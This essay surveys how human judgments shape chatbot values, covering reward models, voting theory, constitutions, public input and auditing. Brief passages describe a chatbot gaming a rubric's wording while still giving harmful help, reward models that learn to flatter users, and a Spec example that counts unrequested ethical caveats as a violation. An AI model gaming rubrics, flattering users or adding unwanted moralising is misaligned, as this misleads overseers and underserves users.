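| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Matched people's choices on helpfulness |
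|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Steps | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Steps, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions use the score that a reply has only a 1% chance of falling below. Suppose a harmful reply has an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, while a safe reply has an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher average, but the safe reply has the higher cautious score, at −0.2 compared with −2.7.

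Predicting the spread didn't make the models safer until the researchers added this caution. Before that, both distributional models preferred harmful replies slightly more often than the ordinary model did. The researchers also tested only what the reward models preferred, and didn't use them to train a chatbot.

The method is more clearly useful for finding disagreement. In the version with an average and a spread, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two datasets. A company that saw such a drop could look for the cause before training a chatbot.

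Two groups with firm and opposite convictions can produce the same spread as one group whose answers change from day to day, so the company would still need repeat tests to tell the two apart. A cautious model also lowers the score of any reply that divides people, including one that a minority rejects out of prejudice, as some annotators might reject any friendly reply about a gay couple's wedding.

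### An election among predicted voters

The Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars became the basis for an actual voting system. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors, or 14 per visitor on average. Their system has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons between outcomes from each voter.
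2. Use them to model how that voter would rank any outcomes, including ones she never saw.
3. Combine the individual models into one model of society's preferences.
4. When a new dilemma arises, use the combined model to predict how everyone would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

The researchers intended the last step for cases in which the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

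They then proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters under certain conditions. The theorem assumes that each outcome has a typical value to society, and that individual rankings vary around it because of independent random noise of the same size for every outcome. The outcome with the highest typical value then wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never makes a winning outcome lose because it gained support.

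The 100 annotators with their three replies don't meet these conditions. The Borda count chooses B and the Copeland rule chooses A, though both satisfy the theorem's requirements for a voting rule. Forty of the annotators have a common reason to put A last, so the disagreement among annotators isn't random noise around a shared view. When the third step compresses such groups into one model with equal noise, it removes the conflict that the voting rule was supposed to settle. The designers then make most of the moral decision when they choose how to combine the individual models.

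Noothigattu and colleagues cite an argument for this kind of system from Conitzer and colleagues, who suggested that combining many people's views could cancel out moral mistakes peculiar to individuals. Combining views would not correct mistakes that most voters share.

### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into collective decisions. In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer and colleagues argued that it should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) supports this view by arguing that every method of learning from preferences already amounts to a collective decision rule, whether or not the developers intended it to.

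Researchers in this field test voting rules against axioms, or conditions that a good rule should meet. One of the least demanding is unanimity, which says that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply should score higher. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that reward models can fail to meet even this condition.

Suppose a reward model scores replies by giving a fixed number of points for each warning and each paragraph. Of the annotators, 60% value a warning at 10 points and a paragraph at 1. The other 40% like short, plain answers and subtract 1 point for either. Almost all the training comparisons are between replies that differ by either one warning or one paragraph. In both kinds of comparison, 60% of annotators prefer the reply with more, so the model learns to give 0.41 points for each warning and the same for each paragraph.

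Both groups prefer a reply with one extra warning to a reply with two extra paragraphs. The first group gains 10 points from the warning and 2 from the paragraphs, while the second group loses 1 point from the warning and 2 from the paragraphs. But the model gives the warning 0.41 points and the paragraphs 0.81, so it ranks the replies in the wrong order.

The model makes this mistake because it couldn't learn from the clicks how much the first group cared about warnings, and it has to use the same two numbers for every reply. If it could give each reply its own score, enough comparisons would correct the error. But then it couldn't score replies that nobody had compared, and scoring those is the main reason to build a reward model.

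My example relies on having few comparisons of the last kind, but Ge and colleagues' theorem doesn't.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees every annotator's choice between every pair of replies, so collecting more answers wouldn't prevent the failure. It also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when a company trains only the last layer of a language model. It applies to the Bradley–Terry loss and many similar ones. It shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work extended the theorem to more flexible reward models.

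*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that Ge and colleagues also found a rule with the guarantees that the usual losses lack. They did this by adapting an existing voting rule to replies described by fixed features.

### How much a pooled score can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far training on comparisons can fall short of what users want. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any chatbot could provide to the average benefit the trained chatbot does provide. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users could have been twice as well off.

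They assume that each reply has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and that each user makes random errors according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number η determines how sharply users respond to differences in value. When η is 5, a user chooses a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, but chooses a reply worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only 62% of the time.

Suppose reply A is worth 1 to about 20% of users and nothing to the other 80%, while every other reply is worth 0.1 to the 80% and nothing to the 20%. When users compare A with another reply, the 20% nearly always choose A and the 80% choose it 38% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. The other replies also win half of theirs. The win rates therefore don't distinguish A from the other replies, although A's average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

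With one comparison from each user, no method can do better than guess in such a case. If there are many replies, it will usually miss A. Gölz and colleagues used this kind of example to prove that the worst-case distortion is at least:

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

With η at 5, this is about 2.5. Ordinary RLHF has a higher worst-case distortion, but when nothing restricts how far the chatbot moves from its earlier behaviour, that distortion is at most the square of this number, or 6.4.

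With such a restriction, the worst case for RLHF can grow exponentially with η. This can happen if annotators mostly compare replies with one that the chatbot hardly ever gives. Suppose they usually see A or B next to a refusal. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how each did against the refusal, and may put the two in the wrong order. If the chatbot rarely refuses, that order matters most. A company could have annotators compare replies drawn from the chatbot, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how much this would improve the guarantee.

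Their analysis favours Nash learning from human feedback, which achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion with or without the restriction. This method trains the chatbot to produce replies that do well in head-to-head comparisons against those of any alternative chatbot, rather than giving each reply a single score. If one reply beats each of the others, the unrestricted method always gives that reply. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it gives each of the three some of the time.

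For the 100 annotators, Nash learning would always choose A, even though 40 of them consider it the worst reply. Whether this choice is good for the annotators as a whole depends on how strongly they prefer some replies to others. Suppose the group of 60 values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the group of 40 values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that people click inconsistently when they care only a little. With η at 5, the first group would choose A over B 62% of the time. B would win 62% of all comparisons between A and B, and Nash learning would choose B. The kidney study gives this assumption some support, because people changed their answers more often when their own weights made two patients nearly equal. But someone who follows a firm rule, such as always choosing the younger patient, may answer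 consistently without feeling strongly.

Collecting a little more data from each annotator can help. Halpern and colleagues cite studies in which, under some conditions on how opinions vary, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of views in a population. A company loses this information if it deletes the record of which answers came from the same annotator. The time an annotator takes to answer may also indicate how strong her preference is.

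All these results concern benefits to the people whose preferences the company collects, and the brother isn't one of them. A chatbot could have a distortion of 1 for its users and still help them find people who are hiding. For questions about harm to others, a low distortion is no evidence that the answers are morally right.

### Keeping more than one view

The company could give some groups' answers more weight. Suppose 80 of its 100 annotators come from one region and 75% of them prefer A, while only 25% of the 20 from another region do. The pooled share is 65%, which gives A a lead of 0.62. If the two regions have equal populations, weighting them equally is fairer, and doing so removes A's lead. However, the weighted result is only about as reliable as an unweighted one from 64 people. Coyne thinks weighting by group can make sense when annotators supply evidence or have authority,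 but probably not when they merely extend the designers' judgment.

Weighting the answers still produces a single score. The other options keep different views separate for longer and would lead to different advice for the sister.

| Approach | What the chatbot would probably do | What the company has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| One score from individual clicks | Suggest the letter | Which replies it chose to compare |
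| One score from majority labels | Explain the search | Overruling the 40% |
| A reward model for each group, aiming to satisfy the least satisfied group | Suggest the letter | Which groups count, and how to compare their scores |
| A reward model for each group, chosen at random by size | Explain the search 60% of the time and suggest the letter 40% of the time | Giving different advice to people in the same situation |
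| A reward model for each user | Whatever the sister prefers | Giving the brother no say |

Two reward models can together reproduce the 100 annotators' answers exactly. One ranks the replies A, B, C, with a weight of 60%, and the other ranks them B, C, A, with a weight of 40%. Halpern and some of his co-authors proposed a way to find a small set of weighted reward models like this from the comparisons alone, without first dividing annotators by age, politics or any other trait.

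The company can then show users more than one reply, which works well for advice. The man whose mother has dementia could read the case for telling her the truth and the case for comforting her, and decide for himself. Showing several replies works badly when one of them might do harm. If the sister sees both replies, she gets the search instructions, so the objections to giving them have no effect.

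In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group answers instead of people. Their system sorts answers by the reasons annotators gave, by an existing list of values or by the annotators' backgrounds. It learns a separate adjustment for each group, and they test whether its predictions are calibrated within each one. For example, if the model predicts a 70% chance of objection to certain replies in one group, about 70% of that group's answers about those replies should be objections.

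For comparisons, the system also divides the gap between two replies' scores by a number it learns for each group. With a gap of 1, a group with a number of 0.5 would prefer the higher-scoring reply 88% of the time, while a group with a number of 2 would prefer it 62% of the time. Parappan and Henao report that their system makes better-calibrated predictions than earlier methods and preserves minority views better. But when the groups come from annotators' reasons, the system needs a reason at test time to determine which group's answer to predict. A chatbot writing to the sister would not have such a reason, so the company would still have to decide whose values apply.

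Training a separate reward model for each person makes the choice of how to combine their answers most explicit. Blair and colleagues point out that a company with such models can openly decide, for instance, to protect the people who would be worst off. Combining the models this way requires scores that mean the same thing for different people, which comparisons between options don't provide. Noothigattu and colleagues make a related point about a kidney allocation project, that even if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, saving the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much.

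Individual models also need more data than most people provide. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that need less data from each user because they treat the user as a mixture of a few common patterns, but they warn that a personalised chatbot may reinforce what its users already believe. Some of these alternatives are far from routine use. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the work connecting them to social choice consists of preprints rather than settled practice.

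### Whether to reflect before counting

Suppose 20 of the 60 annotators who put A first had not considered that the brother might be hiding. When the company raises the possibility, they move the letter (B) to first place, ranking the replies B, A, C. B now beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 100 to 0, so it wins under both the Borda count and majority labels, and the company no longer has to choose between the two rules to settle this case.

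Reflection is much harder to add after the answers have been combined, because the pooled ranking may not be anyone's opinion. The reward model ranks the replies B, A, C, but none of the 100 annotators does. Even if every person's ranking is consistent, the majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no one person is responsible for resolving the contradiction.

Counting first answers still has advantages, because asking people to reflect is expensive and can end up steering their answers. A company could combine the first answers in several ways, such as by individual clicks, majority labels or group weights, and compare the results. If every method ranks the same reply highest, the choice of method doesn't matter for that question. If the results differ, the company can use interviews and discussions to look into that question further. This check would still miss errors that nearly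 all annotators share.

If the sample is good and the question is fair, a vote on first answers measures opinion, and the company can truthfully report that 60% of people preferred A at first sight. The vote is evidence about what is right only if the voters are more likely to be right than wrong, and a voting rule can't supply the facts they lack.

Elections have authority even though they count hasty votes along with careful ones. But voters know that they are making a decision for others, and they generally know what they are deciding. An annotator who is paid to pick the "better" of two replies may not realise that her choice will help set a rule for millions of conversations. If the company wants to claim the authority of a vote, it should at least tell people that they are voting, include the people the result affects, and let voters reject all the options, which the Moral Machine didn't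 allow.

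## Turning judgments into written principles that a model applies

The company could write a rule, for example that the chatbot shouldn't help anyone locate a private person who may be hiding. This would replace counting votes on the estranged brother's address. People's judgments would shape the rule, and a language model would interpret it to judge each reply. One page of rules can replace thousands of votes, so a small change in wording can affect many conversations.

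### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic to avoid harm without any human labels saying which replies were harmful. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, called them a constitution, and used them like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
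2. The researchers ask the model to criticise its reply according to a principle. It answers that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the reply, this time advising against the hack. It can repeat the critique and the revision several times, with a principle drawn at random each time.
4. The researchers train a language model on the final versions.
5. That model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge answers a multiple-choice question about which reply fits a principle better.
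6. A reward model learns from the AI judge's choices about harm, mixed with human choices about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then works as it does in RLHF.

People still chose the principles, labelled replies for helpfulness and wrote the test for the AI judge. The test had 438 pairs of replies, and the researchers decided which reply in each pair was better. In Coyne's terms, it measured how well an AI judge extends its designers' judgment. When the largest models reasoned in writing before choosing, they scored nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

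Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human labels for harm. But the crowdworkers who supplied those labels had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, while those who compared the finished chatbots had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Some of the new chatbot's advantage may come from this difference rather than from replacing human labels with AI ones.

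Bai and colleagues used this method because people can easily read ten principles but can't summarise tens of thousands of labels, and because developers can edit the principles when their aims change, without collecting new labels. They also argued that developers always choose some principles, even if they leave them hidden. They admitted that they had picked their own in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and thought a larger group should rewrite them. They also warned that handing more supervision to AI could obscure how decisions are made.

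According to *C3AI* (2025), Kundu and colleagues found that a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a relatively harmless assistant, but that specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish now

Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. One reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), was that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. The new text gives reasons for its instructions, and Anthropic thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values. A rule against finding people's addresses, given without a reason, would stop the chatbot from helping the sister at all. If the text adds that some people hide because they are in danger, the chatbot has grounds to suggest sending a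 letter through a relative.

Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) puts the constitution's length at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The constitution includes some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank replies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it.

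OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is written mainly for people, who can use it to tell whether a behaviour is a bug or intended. The Spec contains a fairly small set of rules that users and developers can't override, a larger set of defaults that they can, and short examples of difficult cases. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The chatbot should help with the plan, and it violates the Spec if it first raises the need to justify the business ethically. Plenty of people would disagree with that verdict, but because it is published, they can at least read it and dispute it.

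OpenAI also argues that an instruction to be helpful and safe wouldn't be enough, however intelligent the model. In its view, intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but it doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. People have to make those choices, and at OpenAI they are mostly employees. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI also takes in public criticism and feedback forms.

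Some human influence on Claude is less direct. Anthropic expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default because it is trained on human text.

Neither company claims that its models always follow the text. OpenAI reports that later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on its test of compliance with the Spec. The Spec doesn't describe how the models are trained, so readers can't tell from it how much human ratings still contribute.

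### Asking the public to write the principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public draft a constitution. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

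Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything training on a constitution couldn't achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. That left 275. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement got a score equal to the share of the first group that agreed, multiplied by the share of the second:

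score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree that a chatbot should never reveal a relative's address. About 79% of all participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.48. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. But it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered for the software to identify as a group. It also leaves out questions the two groups disagree on, so the constitution would probably contain nothing specific about the brother's address.

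The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They matched the number partly to make the two trained models comparable, and the cutoff had no moral basis.

They also merged statements that repeated an idea, which can change which response scores higher. Suppose a constitution has ten principles, six about avoiding harm and four about access to information, and the company draws one at random for each comparison. If the AI judge chooses the letter under every harm principle and the property search under the others, the letter wins 60% of comparisons and its reward score is 0.41 higher. If the six harm principles are merged into one, the letter wins only 20% and the search scores 1.39 higher. Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times.

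Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

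Participants voted on general statements, not chatbot replies. Someone may readily agree that an AI should protect free speech but dislike what a chatbot says when it follows that principle. People can also vote on a statement with as little reflection as they click on a reply.

### Asking the public about cases

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from people's judgments of replies. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. They ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their ranking, but didn't review OpenAI's Model Spec itself. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English.

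To compare people's views with the Spec, the researchers had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec's text. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement reflects more than support for the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to the text.

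The team used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed amendments. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

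OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, one accepted change clarified that the chatbot may write political content for a broad audience, on any topic or politician, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants also wanted content tailored to specific audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done more work on safeguards.

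These are sensible reasons. A person who ranks four replies to one prompt has no need to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million such prompts. But these reasons also mean that the participants advised OpenAI and had no authority in Coyne's sense, because nothing in the process bound the company. OpenAI also didn't check its final proposals with the participants, so they had no chance to correct any misunderstandings.

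### Inferring principles from people's choices

A builder can also work backwards from people's choices to the standards behind them. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) did this in *CoVal* with the same participants. After ranking the replies to a prompt, people rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. The resulting rubric for each prompt has a full version with about 15 criteria and a core version with up to four that don't conflict.

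One prompt came from a manager who considered women too emotional to lead and asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. In the full rubric, participants favoured a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also a neutral tone that doesn't scold. The core rubric omits both and requires the chatbot to warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. Most of these requirements would make sense to a manager who cared only about his company. The researchers acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

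To turn a rubric into a reward, a language model can check which criteria a reply meets and add up their points. In the full version, each criterion a reply meets contributes:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 8 on average scores 16. One that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 scores 10, even though nobody else saw it. The fourth root keeps popular criteria from dominating the rest, but it also gives one person's idea a good deal of influence.

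Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubric scores with 982 people, using new replies to 140 prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, and the core rubric did as well as the full one.

A chatbot trained on a fixed rubric can also learn to satisfy the rubric's wording without serving its purpose. If the rubric gives points for mentioning the brother's privacy, the chatbot may add a sentence about privacy and then explain the search in full. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a way to update the rubric during training. A language model compares a reply from the chatbot with one from a reference model, writes new criteria based on the differences, and adds them to the rubric. But unless somebody reviews the additions, a model decides which differences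 matter.

Rubrics can also describe an existing reward model. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to find readable criteria that reproduce a reward model's behaviour. They worry that reward models trained on millions of judgments pick up flaws in the labels and habits such as flattering the user. These criteria describe what the model rewards, which may include things no annotator would defend. If one of them is "agrees with the user", the company can ask people whether the model should reward that.

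### Moral verdicts without human labels

The researchers behind *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* tried to do without both labels and principles. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a few random labels and keeps changing them to raise a score:

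score = how well the model can predict each label from all the others − a penalty for contradictions

Suppose the model has provisionally marked "it's polite to quit a job with no notice" as false. That makes "true" a more predictable label for "it's rude to leave without warning", so the two labels support each other. The search continues until all the labels are consistent with each other, after which the researchers can train the model on its own labels.

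They tested four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 examples from the Norm Bank, the dataset used to train Delphi, the labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on human ones, and slightly better for three of the models. The method did worst on the utilitarian part of ETHICS, where models judge which of two experiences is more pleasant. Two of the smaller models reached only 60% on this task. On Delphi's human-rights test, the average failure rate fell from about 12% for the base models to 4.1%.

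"Accurate" here means that the labels matched those of crowdworkers. The Norm Bank records people's first answers, and ETHICS keeps only scenarios on which its annotators largely agreed. The human-rights test uses the Universal Declaration as its standard. People's judgments were therefore still used to grade the model, though no longer to train it. If the model disagreed with the crowdworkers and was right, its answer would still count as an error. The Norm Bank and ETHICS were also public long before these models appeared, so the models may have seen some of the answers.

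The result suggests that a model learns much of ordinary moral opinion from its training text. This helps explain how an AI judge can apply a short constitution, since it has already learned something about what people mean by "harmful" or "rude". The result doesn't show that coherence leads to good verdicts, because the score doesn't measure right and wrong, and a consistently prejudiced model could score well.

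### Whether this counts as reflection

Writing a principle down can correct inconsistent answers. An annotator may object to helping a man find his sister but not to helping a woman find her brother. A rule about people who may be hiding covers both cases, and anyone who wants to treat them differently has to explain how they differ. OpenAI says that its staff often reach real consensus once they make themselves describe a trade-off precisely. Few annotators have time for this kind of reflection, although the people doing it work for the company.

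Cases do much less to correct the principles, which stay fixed during training. Suppose the constitution says that the chatbot must never encourage deception. The chatbot tells the man to remind his mother every evening that her husband is dead, and the reply passes the critique because it obeys the rule. The 2022 procedure has no step for revising the rule in response to the mother's distress.

OpenAI's collective alignment work came closer to reflective equilibrium than the other projects, because people's judgments about cases led to proposed changes in the text. But, as in ordinary RLHF, nobody showed participants the principle their ranking conflicted with and asked whether they still held to it.

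Another difficulty is that the model has to interpret the principles. OpenAI gives the example of a line in the Spec saying that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different interpretations of that line can lead to different rankings of the same replies, and OpenAI expects its results to vary with the model that does the ranking. A company that switches to a new AI judge could therefore change its chatbot's values even if the written principles stay the same.

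Defenders can fairly reply that annotators also read instructions differently, and that their readings are harder to inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a constitution, unlike crowdworkers' choices, lets the public understand and debate the values going into a model. This is the best argument for the approach, and it holds even if the first draft is poor, because critics can point to the sentence they want changed. But it applies only to the text, because the public can't debate an interpretation that exists only in the AI judge's choices.

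A company could reveal some of those interpretations by having several different models apply the same text to the same cases. Suppose three models judge 200 requests to find a missing relative and agree on 170. The other 30 show where the text can be read in more than one way, so people should decide those and add the clearest decisions to the text as examples. They should also review a sample of the 170, since the models may share a mistake.

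The company could then show the annotators the rule and what it implies for the sister, for a violent former partner and for an adult looking for a birth mother. Some may accept the rule and change their first answer about the sister. Others may keep their answer about the birth mother and ask for an exception. OpenAI acknowledges that it would need to go back and ask people about a proposed rule and its effects on the model's behaviour to find out whether the rule matches what they want.

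## Checking what the trained model has learned

A reward model can score replies for the wrong reasons even if the company collected human judgments carefully or replaced them with written rules. An auditor usually starts with judgments that the company kept out of training and counts how often the model gives the higher score to the reply people chose. To interpret a result such as 78%, the auditor needs to know how often people agree with each other and how often they give the same answer when asked again.

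### How high agreement could go

As in the kidney study, inconsistency and disagreement limit how accurate any model can be. An auditor can estimate this limit from m, the rate at which two answers to the same question match. The limit lies between:

m and (1 + √(2m − 1)) / 2

Pairs of OpenAI's labelers agreed about 73% of the time in 2022, so the best possible model would have matched between 73% and 84% of their choices. The limit is 84% if every question is equally contested, and 73% if everyone agrees on some questions and answers the rest at random. OpenAI's reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by labelers they had trained on, which could be anywhere from about 1 to about 11 points below the limit.

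If the model's input identifies who is answering, the auditor should calculate m from the same person's repeated answers. Otherwise, the auditor should calculate it from pairs of answers by different people.

Small panels make people seem to agree more than they do. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had people compare answers to moral dilemmas, and on average 72% to 73% of raters sided with the majority. The study planned for eight raters per comparison. If eight raters chose between two answers by coin toss, the majority would average 64%, so part of the observed agreement could be chance.

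High agreement also doesn't rule out a mistake that the annotators share. To find such a mistake, the auditor needs a standard from outside the labels, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Delphi's test.

### Comparing shares instead of majorities

Suppose 60 out of 100 people find an action acceptable. A model that always calls it acceptable gets the majority verdict right but misses the disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset to measure this kind of error.

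The researchers took posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with the verdicts and reasons in the replies. Because chatbots tend to side with a story's narrator and may have memorised well-known posts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's usual framing, and kept only the retellings it never recognised as forum content. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma.

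They asked each chatbot for as many verdicts as people had given, then calculated:

difference = |share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of the chatbot's verdicts that did|

In the example above, the difference is 0.40. OpenAI's GPT models had the lowest average difference of any model family, at 0.25, and Claude models averaged 0.28. A panel that drew on all ten models averaged 0.22. The chatbots did well where people nearly all agreed, but the GPT models' difference rose to about 0.34 on the most divided dilemmas, where even the best models often repeated one verdict. Some of that difference is sampling error. With 32 verdicts from people and 32 from the chatbot, a chatbot with exactly the right probabilities would still average a difference of about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma.

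The chatbots also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values. The chatbots' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the chatbots' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A few models will naturally give less varied reasons than a crowd of commenters, but a chatbot that advises millions of people also draws on this narrow range.

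To widen the range, the researchers sampled values in proportion to how often commenters had mentioned them on each topic, and told the chatbot to judge by those values. The average difference fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. On the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. This last result is weak evidence that the chatbot understood those dilemmas, because if their majorities ranged evenly from 50% to 60%, a program that always split its verdicts in half would also be 5 points off on average.

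The verdicts come from one English-language forum, and the chatbots are older than those now in use, but the method is easy to adapt to a reward model. The auditor uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the gap between two scores into a predicted share, then compares it with the actual share. This can reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy. In Wu's runs with reversed labels, for example, the gaps shrank long before the model started picking the wrong replies.

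### Whether the model notices what matters

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that matching people's verdicts on tidy cases doesn't show moral competence. They surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' ethics. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer. Only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information.

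They mainly object that whoever writes a test case has already picked out the facts that matter. "A woman wants the address of a brother who cut off contact" leaves out the hundreds of other details in a real conversation. A model that judges the short version correctly might overlook the brother's wishes if the woman mentioned them once, between a question about train times and a story about her cat.

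They also doubt that most difficult moral questions have a reference answer, since reasonable people disagree about them. They would instead check whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, rest on adequate reasons and stay consistent across similar cases, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This is a fairer test of a chatbot that advises people with different values. But somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, so the test still depends on human moral judgments.

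The survey tested no models, so the evidence comes from the two experiments in *Discerning What Matters*, which all three survey authors also worked on. In the first, six language models and members of the public answered 12 published dilemmas, and 590 raters compared the answers on five skills. No model did significantly worse than the public on any skill. GPT-4o's answers would beat the public's about 58% of the time on identifying the morally relevant features, based on the fitted scores.

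The second experiment used 586 raters and 12 new stories, which had irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. This time, three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 41% of comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek's model 47%. The other three models did about as well as the public.

These results support the warning about tidy cases, but they don't isolate the cause, because the second set of stories was both new and noisier. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each story, which made the public harder to beat. The test still depended on raters' quick preferences, so the finding that professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment may reflect the raters' limits as much as the philosophers'.

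A later study by much of the same group had more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 short cases and added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history as a distraction. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of the cases with and without the distractions. The number of features often changed, but their meaning stayed similar enough to pass the researchers' threshold.

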